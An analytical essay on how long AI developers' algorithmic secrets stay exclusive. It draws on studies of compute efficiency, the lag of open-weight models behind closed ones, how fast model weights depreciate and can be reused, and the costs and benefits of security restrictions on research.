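The period effect measures progress that all developers share. The company effect measures how much better one developer's models do than those of small developers, given the same compute and period. The remainder is specific to the individual model. A company effect of c corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(c/0.789). DeepSeek's effect is 0.282, so its gain is about 2.3×. Microsoft's gain is about 60×.

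Company effects explained 14–18% of the differences in performance, and up to 34% in narrower samples of major developers. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 over the period. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, far more than to company effects or shared progress.

That last figure rests mainly on two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best performers at the start and end of the period. The compute figures for large closed models are outsiders' guesses, and the one for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, looks too high. It is eight times Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4, a later model that used an unusually large amount of compute. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute as assumed, and the rest of the equation stayed the same, the contribution of extra compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 points of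 log-odds. The total improvement was 2.5 points, so compute would still account for most of it. Mertens and colleagues also found that compute dominated when they left out the models with guessed figures.

The largest differences were within companies. After allowing for compute and date, a company's models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A company presumably knows much the same things when it trains two models in the same period, so company secrets can't explain most of this spread. Some models specialise in subjects that the test doesn't cover, and others have extra training that suits the test. Many are also variants of the same model, since 770 entries on the main leaderboard came from only 211 base models.

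### Why a company effect isn't a secret's lifetime

The study is good evidence that some developers get more out of their compute than others, especially with small models, but it doesn't show that they have lasting secrets. The company effect includes good datasets, skilled engineers and the use of a larger model as a teacher, and it combines published methods with unpublished ones. For example, Nvidia's Minitron 4B was the smallest model from a major developer to pass one fairly low score. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the larger model's outputs, a technique it has published.

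The effect is also constant over time by design. Suppose a company has a secret worth 4× in 2023, every rival learns it by the start of 2024, and the company releases the same number of models each year. The equation would give the company an advantage of about 2× in both years, although its real advantage was 4× in 2023 and nothing in 2024. Mertens and colleagues note that innovations that change over time are counted in the remainder instead. The study therefore can't show how long any technique stayed exclusive, or even which techniques mattered.

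The analysis is least informative about the companies with the most secrets. The estimated gain for OpenAI is about 10×, but the uncertainty in its company effect alone would allow anything from 0.2× to more than 500×. The effects for Anthropic and xAI are similarly uncertain. The main analysis also leaves out reasoning models, including o1, because nobody had good figures for their inference compute. It therefore misses the most important proprietary method of the period, and its coverage ends just as rivals were learning to copy that method.

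Mertens and colleagues conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. This is plausible for the know-how for making efficient small models, but measuring the same company's advantage every year would test it much better. If the advantage kept shrinking while the company used the same methods, rivals would probably be learning them.

### How fast followers need less compute

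Followers can match a leader's old models without knowing its method. In an informal analysis of models released from 2023 to 2025, one analyst estimated that the training compute needed to reach an existing level of ability fell by a factor of about 60 each year. For each of a series of scores on a general index of AI ability, the analyst found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them, then fitted a line through those models to get a rate of progress. The estimate is an average of these rates, with more weight given to those with better data.

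The estimate is very rough. The median rate was 16× a year, and the analyst's overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Each trend line is based on a handful of models. At one score, six models released within seven months implied progress of about 30,000× a year. Grok 3 was the first of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. The gap arose because the line began with an inefficient model, not because training methods improved tenfold in a week.

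The estimate also mixes several kinds of progress. It includes distillation by design, so a follower gets full credit for ability gained from a leader's expensive model. Later developers have had more chances to tune their models to popular tests, and test questions may have leaked into their training text. Many of the newer models also think for longer before answering, which raises their scores but doesn't count as training compute.

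Even so, a rate like this puts a useful limit on what some secrets are worth. Suppose a secret lets its holder reach a given level of performance with a third of the compute others need. If the compute followers need falls 60× a year, they make up the difference in about three months. At 20× a year it takes a little over four months, and at 2× a year it takes 19. By then, even if the secret has stayed hidden, a rival could use other methods to build an equally good model with the same compute the holder used, although the holder may well have moved on to a better one.

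### How far open models are behind

The lag between closed and open models is the most direct public measure of how fast followers catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open model on 3 December 2026, and the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's developer released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

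Other measurements from 2026 give longer lags. In May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January, but it counted an open model as having caught up if the difference in scores could plausibly be due to chance. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the average to six months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag was about two months.

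The difference between two months and eight comes largely from the choice of tests. CAISI included some that aren't public, so developers couldn't tune their models to them. V4 Pro did nearly as well as the leading models on several well-known maths and science tests, but much worse on hidden software tasks and abstract puzzles. Epoch AI warns that its own figure probably understates the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

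The lag also varies by skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested hacking skills and found that open models had narrowed the gap from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. A later estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of that range. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to treating the gap as a single distance because doing so hides which abilities the models have.

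| Source and date | Open model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas, with some hidden tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | General ability | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking skills | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking skills | 6–7 months |
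| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

### Why a lag in ability isn't a lag in knowledge

These figures measure when models came out, which can be long after developers learned how to make them, so they don't measure how long a method stayed secret. Suppose a leader discovers a method in January and releases a model that uses it in June. A rival sees the model, works out the method by August, trains for three months and releases an equally good model in November. The lag in ability is five months, but the leader had the method to itself for seven.

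Now suppose a researcher who changed jobs told the rival everything in February, but the rival couldn't get enough chips until August. Its model would still come out in November, and the lag in ability would still be five months, even though the secret had lasted only one month.

A shortage of compute could plausibly explain much of the measured lag. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of the GLM models) combined. A company with so little compute could know exactly how a leading model works and still be unable to train one like it.

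However, the way the same companies use their compute suggests that they don't know everything the leaders do. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more of it on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI. If they could copy the leaders' finished recipes, they would need far fewer experiments. This is only indirect evidence that leaders still have secrets, because some of the experiments may test new ideas or adapt known methods to the companies' own chips and data.

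Distillation, by contrast, can make insights seem exclusive for less time than they are, because a follower can match a leader's scores without knowing its methods. Leaders may also have better unreleased models, as Raschka points out, and those could contain insights that no public comparison can detect.

Comparing open models with closed ones is the wrong way to judge whether an insight is exclusive to one developer. OpenAI's closest rivals include Google and Anthropic, which also keep their best models closed. If all three discovered the same method in the same month, none of them would have exclusive use of it, but open models could still be half a year behind. Companies also change their minds about what to release. Meta launched Muse Spark without its weights and later published the weights of version 1.2. Releasing weights can immediately shorten the measured lag between open and closed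 models, even if rivals learn very little about how to train such a model.

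## How quickly do weights lose value, and can a successor reuse them?

Anyone who has a model's weights, enough chips and the right software can run the model the same day, without doing any research. But the weights stay as they were when training ended, so using the model doesn't add knowledge of later events or better methods to them. Engineers can connect the model to better tools or make it run faster, but changing the weights takes more training.

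A new model usually can't load an old model's weights, because each number has a meaning only at one place in one calculation. For example, if a layer of the old model uses a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (about 16.8 million) and the new model's layer needs 5,120 by 5,120 (about 26.2 million), the old file has no values for the other 9.4 million. Even if the shapes match, when the developer changes the tokenizer, the row of numbers that used to stand for "river" may now stand for "tax". If nothing has changed, the weights load correctly but only reproduce the old model.

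### The falling price of a fixed ability

How much old weights can earn depends mostly on how cheaply customers can get the same results from another model. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 MIT study by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, measured this cost using prices from April 2024 to late 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the price per token. Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall, some as high as 1,000× a year, used only the price per token. This can mislead, because a reasoning model with half the price per token costs twice as much to use if it writes four times as many tokens.

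They then fitted this equation:

log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds of a correct answer) + β₂ × time

β₂ captures how quickly the cost falls when the score stays the same. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals for all models.

| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, without the effect of cheaper hardware |
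|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | Too little data | Too little data |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a fall of 5–10× a year, of which algorithms account for about 3×. They estimated algorithms' contribution using open-weight models because any company can host them, so competition should keep prices close to running costs. The price of a closed model can also fall because its owner accepts a smaller profit.

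The 3× figure is less certain than the overall fall. When they included open models that weren't the best value of their time, the cost of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2× a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would explain. They suspect that many developers were prioritizing other things, such as speed. The 3× figure also resembles the threefold yearly fall in training compute that Ho and colleagues estimated, but it measures the cost of running models, and a technique such as distillation can cut one much more than the other.

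If prices fall 5–10× a year, a service that sells for $100 today will sell for $10–20 in a year and $1–4 in two. The owner of the old weights can't cut costs nearly as fast, because many of the better methods are built into new models and don't help the old one. Suppose it spends $60 on chips for each $100 of service. That is a gross margin of 40%, about what Anthropic projected in December 2025 (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, *Can AI companies become profitable?*, 2026). Hardware gets about 30% cheaper a year, so the $60 would fall to $42 after one year. On these assumptions, the market price would fall below the cost of running the old weights after about five months at 5× a year, or three months at 10×. Better serving software or customers who are slow to switch would delay this.

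Prices fall fastest for the most advanced abilities. The cost of achieving a given science score fell by a factor of 31 a year among the highest-scoring models and 1.7 a year among the lowest-scoring. At those rates, $100 of service would cost about $3 a year later in the first group and $59 in the second. A leading model's weights therefore lose much of their earning power while still new, whereas a cheap model for simple tasks can hold its price for longer.

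Developers rarely cut the price of an existing closed model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data. Companies usually release a better-value model instead, so old weights often compete with their developer's next model. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that customers paid 40% less per task with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, which had apparently come out about two months earlier.

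### How long flagship models stay in service

GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for four months, from August to December 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI earned $6 billion from all its products in that time and spent about $4 billion on the compute to run them. The remaining $2 billion didn't cover the roughly $5 billion OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. At the same monthly profit, GPT-5 would have needed about ten months as flagship to pay that back.

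They compare leading models to rapidly depreciating infrastructure, and note that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. The calculation counts the full $5 billion against GPT-5, but they point out that the research probably also informs later models such as GPT-6. If half of that money bought knowledge that OpenAI kept using, GPT-5 itself had to earn back only $2.5 billion, and it came close. Whether GPT-5 was a good investment therefore depends partly on how long the insights behind it last.

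Anthropic's revenue also depends on new models. Models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of its current revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), which draws on the company's filing for its share sale.

Models stay available long after they stop being flagships. The table shows the time from the date in each model's name to its retirement from the developer's main API, based on Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's published schedule.

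| Model | Date in name | Retirement | Months available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 15 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 (planned) | 21 |
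| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 |

Companies can retire a model while people still want to use it. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, and its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* also cites the cost and complexity of keeping old models public. An old model can have loyal users and still earn less per chip than its replacement would. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying users preferred it or needed more time to switch. OpenAI (2026) says it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026 but kept it available to programmers.

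Scientists keep using models for longer than the market does, but they too are moving on sooner. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, followed 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cite them, and counted only papers that used a model as part of their method. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of those from 2023 after about 18 months. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half its peak. Lifespan was 23% shorter with each later release year, so a model released four years after another would last about a third as long.

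The true decline may be slower, because Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising at the end of 2025, and these could include the longest-lived recent ones. Still, the result held when the analysis was limited to models above various minimum ages. Release year also predicted lifespan better than a model's size or whether its weights were public.

### Training the same weights further

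A developer can reuse old weights by continuing to train them. It loads the weights, raises the learning rate again and trains on new text or tasks. The usual risk is that the model loses old abilities as it learns new ones, so developers often mix in some of the earlier kind of text. When Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further to make Composer 2, the score on Cursor's own test rose by 25 points.

Developers can also reuse weights after a small change in architecture, as DeepSeek did when it added sparse attention to V3.1 to make V3.2. For V4, which changed far more, DeepSeek started again from random weights. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has reused weights or started again. Sevilla and colleagues think GPT-5.2 may have a different base model from GPT-5, despite the similar name, because it has a later knowledge cutoff and reportedly a new architecture.

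### Expanding a dense model into a mixture of experts

Engineers can turn a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture-of-experts model by "upcycling" it. They copy the large block of weights in each layer several times, make each copy an expert, and add a new router. They leave the attention weights unchanged.

Suppose a dense model has 8 billion weights, 6 billion of them in these blocks. With eight copies of each block, the new model has 50 billion weights (8 × 6 billion, plus the other 2 billion). If the router picks two experts per token, the model uses 14 billion weights for each token. At first, all the experts in a layer give the same output, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one as long as the router's weights for the two chosen experts add up to 1. Further training then makes the experts differ.

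The new model starts with everything the old one could do, but it inherits the old model's tokenizer, layer count and layer width. Its experts begin as identical copies, so they may take a long time to specialise. A developer planning a very long training run gains less from reusing the old weights and has more reason to choose a better design from the beginning.

In the closest measured result from 2026, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues got a gain of up to 1.8× from model growth. This shows that weights can be useful in a larger network than the one they were trained in. But the researchers planned both stages together, and reusing last year's finished flagship model is probably harder.

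Growing compute budgets also limit how much reuse can save. If a developer's budget grows 4.1-fold in a year, last year's entire pre-training run used only 24% as much compute as the new one, and a run from two years ago used 6%. If better methods also let the developer recreate last year's model with a third of the original compute, reusing its weights saves at most 8% of the new budget. Reuse is worth much more to a company with little compute than to one at the frontier. Cursor, for example, can start from weights that would have been very expensive for it to train itself.

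### Moving fine-tuning changes to a related model

To keep only what fine-tuning added, a developer can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and add the difference to a newer base. For example, if fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the developer adds 0.03 to the same weight in the newer base, so 0.48 becomes 0.51. This takes almost no compute because it involves only subtraction and addition.

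The method needs two models of the same shape, and normally one must descend from the other or both from a common ancestor. When two models start from different random weights, the part that detects French in one may sit where the other has a part that detects dates, so adding the +0.03 there would alter something unrelated. Even related models' weights may differ too much, so the developer has to test the result and often train it a little more. Averaging several sets of changes is also risky, which is partly why DeepSeek merged V4's specialists by distillation.

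Commercial customers usually can't try this with closed models, because they never receive the weights. OpenAI shuts down customers' fine-tuned versions along with the base model, and from January 2027 even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-service platform. A business that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 keeps its examples and what it learned from preparing them, but loses the model it made.

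### Using an old model to teach a new one

Distillation works across architectures because the new model learns from the old one's outputs rather than its weights. A developer that holds the weights can do this more efficiently than a rival because, at each position in a passage, it can see the old model's full set of probabilities, for example 90% for "Paris", 6% for "Lyon" and very little for everything else. A rival usually sees only the word that the model chose. Matching the full probabilities is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer, since otherwise their lists of possible next tokens don't match.

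Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model took about 4 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI, while pre-training V3, which shares R1's base model, took about 3,700 times as many. But the smaller model needs its own pre-training first, so distillation saves the training needed to develop particular skills, not all the training needed to make a model.

The largest new model can't surpass an older one by imitating it, so a retired flagship is most useful for training small, cheap models. It can still help a stronger successor by filtering text, rewriting documents (which doesn't need a leading model) or checking answers. The weights therefore keep some value for the company after customers stop paying for them, although a newer model can soon do most of these jobs better.

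### What weights reveal about how they were made

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. Running a model requires knowing the number of layers, the kind of attention and how the router picks experts. An engineer with the weights and the code to run them can therefore copy most of the architecture, and can also measure which experts respond to which kinds of text.

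The training recipe is much harder to recover. The final weights don't include the data mixture, the learning rate at each stage, the reinforcement-learning tasks or the graders. Many different recipes could produce models that behave similarly, so the data recipes of open models can stay private even though anyone can download the weights.

Failed experiments leave even less trace. A developer may have tried 20 kinds of attention before choosing one, and someone who has only the weights can see which one was chosen but not why the other 19 were rejected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million for training V3 covered only the final run and left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Much of that hardware served other purposes, so the difference between the two figures doesn't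 measure what it cost to learn how to train V3, but the cost of one successful run is still a poor guide to that amount.

### Commercial value and capacity for harm

A model's price falls when customers can get something better or cheaper, but its ability to do harm doesn't depend on what else is available. A model that can guide someone through an attack on a hospital's network can still do so after its developer releases a better one. Retiring a model ends access through the developer's own service but doesn't affect copies that someone has stolen or downloaded. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the original weights of its retired models for the long term.

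Old weights can become more dangerous over time. If hardware keeps getting 30% cheaper a year, running the same model will cost about a third as much after three years, for criminals as well as customers. New techniques can also make the model more capable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that fine-tuning, better prompts and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) are cheap enough for small teams or even individuals to strengthen public base models. Someone with an old flagship model's weights could do the same. An evaluation done at release may therefore underestimate what the model can do two years later.

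But an old model's hacking skills are worth less to an attacker once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find. A theft also adds less harm once open models catch up, which the UK AI Security Institute estimates took about four to seven months for hacking skills. After that, a thief can do little with the old weights that other people can't do with a freely downloadable model, although the total danger is no smaller.

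## Should developers protect secrets as durable assets?

Stolen weights give a thief only an existing model, while someone who learns how a developer trains its models can use that knowledge to build new ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage", because the holder can apply a better training method to several model generations and adapt it to different chips. They conclude that certain insights are in some respects more strategically valuable than any single model. But even if an insight will keep working, security is worth paying for only if rivals would otherwise get the insight sooner.

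### How long secrets would have to last

RAND's argument applies mainly to thieves who have the compute, data and engineers to carry out a stolen training recipe. Others would gain little from it, although they could sell it to a better-equipped buyer or use it to fix one particular weakness. RAND doesn't recommend which insights to protect, but it suggests that a company might reasonably defend its weights against foreign intelligence agencies and its insights only against opportunistic hackers.

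In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a much stronger case, arguing that companies need to secure their secrets years before they need equally strong security for weights. Stealing GPT-4's weights without the recipe wouldn't help China much, Aschenbrenner argued, but researchers were already developing the methods that would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner thought these secrets could be as valuable as having 10 to 100 times as much compute.

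This estimate assumes that secrets stay exclusive for a long time. Aschenbrenner starts from a trend in which algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer needs about two years of progress that no rival has to be 10× ahead, and about four years to be 100× ahead. Aschenbrenner expected further gains on top of the trend, which would shorten both periods, and expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets. At the trend rate, a six-month lead would put a developer only about 1.8× ahead. In 2026, researchers measured lags in ability of about two to eight months, though a lag in ability isn't the same as a lag in knowledge.

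The short lags don't refute Aschenbrenner, who also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Either leaks or independent discovery would keep the gap small. DeepSeek, for example, could have caught up with o1 without theft.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a 2026 blog post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders doubt that companies have much "secret sauce". Buck estimates that working inside a leading company would be about as informative as seeing all semi-public information about AI, including rumours, 2.5 months early. They think algorithms and architecture have historically been the least important part of what insiders know. Their main evidence is that open models aren't far behind closed ones, despite having less compute and worse data. But they add that distillation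 probably makes the open developers' algorithms look better than they are.

The 2.5-month figure measures how useful inside information is for making AI go well, not its commercial value. A trick that cuts training costs by a third could be very valuable to a rival even if a safety researcher would learn almost nothing from it. So Buck and Anders could be right about most secrets even if some are extremely valuable to a competitor.

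They also describe two secrets that clearly mattered. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling rule before DeepMind published it, so at least three companies had it and none had an exclusive lead. OpenAI had early work on reasoning by November 2023, ten months before the public saw o1. That head start was real, but much shorter than the years in Aschenbrenner's argument.

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is part of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast. Dean imagines ranking everything a company has learned in the past month by usefulness and keeping the top 10 kilobytes of text. Under this definition, the company is secure against a given kind of attacker if there is a 95% chance that no more than one kilobyte of that text leaks. One kilobyte is about 170 words, whereas Dean puts the weights of a leading model at 2 terabytes. Dean calls this roughly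 a million-fold difference, but by these figures it is two billion-fold.

Dean's measure treats secrecy as protecting a steady flow of new findings. This makes sense if old secrets soon spread or go out of date, but it misses durable ones. A training method that a company discovered two years ago and still has to itself wouldn't count, even if it were the company's most valuable secret.

### What early knowledge of RLHF would have been worth

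RLHF is a good test of RAND's claim because much of its later history is public. The core idea appeared in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI described a full process for language models in its InstructGPT paper of March 2022. Someone who stole the idea in 2016 would have had little to use it on, because the transformer came out only in 2017. Someone who stole the InstructGPT recipe in 2021 would have gained much more, but would have lost most of that advantage when OpenAI published it.

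The general approach of training a model on judgements about its answers has remained useful, but the individual parts have lasted less well. RAND's appendix lists direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning loop. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei described training models to follow a set of written principles instead of relying on human feedback. DeepSeek's V4 later judged its own attempts against written criteria. A rival that stole the 2022 recipe would have had to replace much of it by 2026 to keep up, although it could have learned many of the replacements from published papers.

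Companies probably did keep some related knowledge to themselves. Buck and Anders write that outsiders know very little about how leading companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. A company's instructions to the people who rate answers and its experience of what goes wrong are also much harder to copy than the basic idea.

RAND's stronger claim was that the advantage would have compounded across every later generation. But a developer that first learned RLHF in 2022 could use it in its next model and get much the same direct benefit as one that had known about it for years. The earlier developer's lead could grow only indirectly, for example if a better product brought in revenue that paid for a larger model. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a lead of this kind, and Buck and Anders think it has since shrunk considerably.

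### An illustrative model of a secret's value

A simple calculation shows how exclusivity and growing budgets pull in opposite directions. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a secret gives a 1.5× gain on a training run that costs $100 million. A rival without it would have to spend $150 million for the same result, so the secret is worth $50 million to its holder. For the next model generation:

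new value = old value × budget growth × chance it still works × chance it is still exclusive

| Example | Budget growth | Chance it still works | Chance it is still exclusive | Value in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training method | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $60 million |
| The same method, more likely to spread | 3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | $36 million |
| The same method, with a flat budget | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $20 million |
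| Trick for one type of chip | 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | $27 million |

In the first row, the secret gains value because the developer now spends three times as much on training, even though the chance that the secret both works and remains exclusive is only 40%. The value rises whenever the chance of staying exclusive is above about 42%, if the other two numbers are unchanged. If each row's numbers hold for another generation, the value reaches $72 million in the first row and falls to about $26 million in the second.

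Budget growth can easily dominate the result. Amodei told CFR that the amount companies were willing to spend was rising roughly 10× a year. At that rate, even the value of the secret in the second row would rise to $120 million, but budgets can't keep growing that fast for long. Amodei also said that some "$100 million secrets" are only a few lines of code. That is plausible for a company spending $500 million on a training run, since a modest 1.2× gain would be worth $100 million.

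The figures measure the holder's advantage over rivals, which is smaller than the benefit of using the method. In both of the first two rows, the developer can expect to save $120 million (3 × 0.8 × $50 million) in the next generation, whether or not rivals have the method.

Protection is worth even less. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no rival discovers the method independently before the next generation, and a separate 60% chance that nobody leaks or steals it. The chance that it stays exclusive is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Perfect security would prevent leaks and theft but not independent discovery, so it would raise that chance only to 50%. The secret's expected value would rise from $36 million to $60 million, making perfect security worth $24 million for that generation.

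The model leaves out a lot. It keeps the gain at 1.5×, although some gains grow or shrink with compute. It counts only savings on training, so it gives no value to software that makes a larger model possible. It treats exclusivity as all or nothing, although a leak to one small company does much less damage than publication. It also assumes that the chances are independent, but methods that keep working as models grow may be the ones rivals are most likely to find.

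The largest omission is how much the rival that obtains the secret spends on training. A rival that spends $10 million would save at most $5 million with the same method, and nothing if its engineers couldn't make it work. A rival that spends $1 billion could save $500 million, ten times as much as the company it stole from would save. A developer that considers only its own savings could badly underestimate how hard a large competitor or a government would try to get the secret.

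### Which insights to restrict

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing sensitive research into compartments, each open only to certain employees, and suggest tighter restrictions for techniques that transfer unusually well or stay useful unusually long. This is a sensible start, but if rivals are about to discover such a technique anyway, or can see it in the product, strict rules will slow down the developer's own staff and protect very little.

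Secrecy helps most when rivals would learn an insight mainly through a leak. RAND gives the concept of reasoning models as an example of something outsiders can easily notice. Developers may do better to stop trying to keep such broad ideas secret and instead protect details that a product doesn't reveal, such as training tasks, graders and records of failed experiments.

Developers also have to decide how many people need the details. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company had fairly broad access to its insights and could probably reproduce secrets from memory. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people need the key details of any one breakthrough, although more may need the basic idea. In Dean's forecast, up to 1% of the people with access to recent secrets are leaking them to a rival state. At 1%, if people leak independently, a group of 200 has an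 87% chance of including at least one leaker, and a group of 30 has a 26% chance.

*Situational Awareness* uses trading firms to show that such secrets can last. Aschenbrenner had heard from several people that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their edge. This is a good answer to the claim that short secrets are impossible to guard. But AI developers reveal something about their methods with every release, while trading firms don't have to sell theirs to the public in a product.

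Developers may have safety reasons as well as commercial ones for restricting an insight. RAND distinguishes general improvements from techniques that would make it easier to build weapons of mass destruction. A company might want to keep a dangerous technique secret even if its main competitors already know it, because many other people don't. Such a secret would be worth zero under the value model, so safety decisions need a separate assessment of who could use the technique and what harm they could do.

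### When to lift restrictions

Governments have long kept secrets after the reason for secrecy has gone. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the Second World War. Officials could lift an order if the enemy already had similar technology or the invention no longer had strategic value. But reviewers from four agencies had to agree, which took two to six months, and one contemporary account described a "natural tendency" to leave the order in force to be safe. Of the 4,837 orders listed in one agency's records, officials lifted only 311 individually. The government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders together in November 1945.

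A 1951 law made secrecy orders expire after one year unless an agency renews them, and it lets inventors appeal. AI developers could copy this rule with a shorter term. A year is too long for many of their secrets, because a rival can catch up within months, as DeepSeek did with o1, and a company can replace its own technique even sooner. If restrictions expired after three or six months unless renewed, someone would have to explain why a secret still deserved protection.

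A company reviewing a secret could start by checking whether it still uses the technique, whether anyone has published something equivalent, and whether a product has revealed it. If the secret no longer provides a lead, the company can first share it with all its researchers, which restores most of the lost productivity at little risk. It can publish later, once it has checked that the details don't reveal a newer method or a dangerous capability.

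Companies can easily misjudge whether rivals know their secrets. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew it was using reinforcement learning to train reasoning. A company that makes this mistake might relax its security too soon. A company can just as easily believe a method is still secret when it isn't, because a rival that discovers the same method has no reason to announce it.

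A company can't wait for a breakthrough before building a secure facility to protect it. RAND warns that isolated buildings and staff-vetting programmes can take years to set up, which is longer than many insights stay exclusive. The company therefore has to invest in security for a long series of secrets, most of them still undiscovered, and regularly remove old ones from protection. This is the best argument for spending heavily on security even if each secret is short-lived.

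### What secrecy costs research

RAND uses a fictional company to show how security restrictions make it harder for researchers to share information. Dr Chen, a researcher who selects training text, needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data. With no restrictions, a colleague sends her the whole recipe. With informal need-to-know rules, her manager asks the other team for a summary. At the strictest of RAND's five security levels, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on her request, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her area on a storage device.

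Dr Chen eventually gets an answer, but she can't look through the recipe and notice something that nobody thought to put in the summary. This matters because AI techniques often depend on each other, and which data works best can depend on the model. RAND acknowledges that banning staff from working in more than one top compartment is particularly difficult in AI, where researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. The experts it consulted mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the strictest measures were worth it.

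Nobody has published a good measurement of how much compartmentalizing information slows down AI research. Aschenbrenner argues that America would do better to keep 90% of its speed than to let rivals steal everything immediately. A developer working at 90% speed loses about 2.4 months of progress over two years, which would shrink a six-month lead to 3.6 months. If total theft would erase the lead, even perfect security increases the expected lead only when the chance of such theft is above 40%. Aschenbrenner also points out that a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its domestic competitors, so the national interest could justify more security than any one company would choose.

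Secrecy can also slow other inventors. Gross compared wartime inventions that stayed secret for different lengths of time. Among secret patents from inventors outside the government's main research programme, those filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, which had spent much longer under secrecy orders. This estimate allows for differences between ordinary patents from those years. The gap appeared mainly in citations from patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which Gross interprets as a "lost generation" of follow-on inventions.

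The orders did help keep inventions secret, however. New technical words from the titles of secret patents remained rare in books and other patents until 1945, then suddenly became more common. Gross detected no loss of later citations for the government's research contractors. These contractors could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers. Controlled sharing may therefore have prevented some of the damage, though Gross didn't test this directly.

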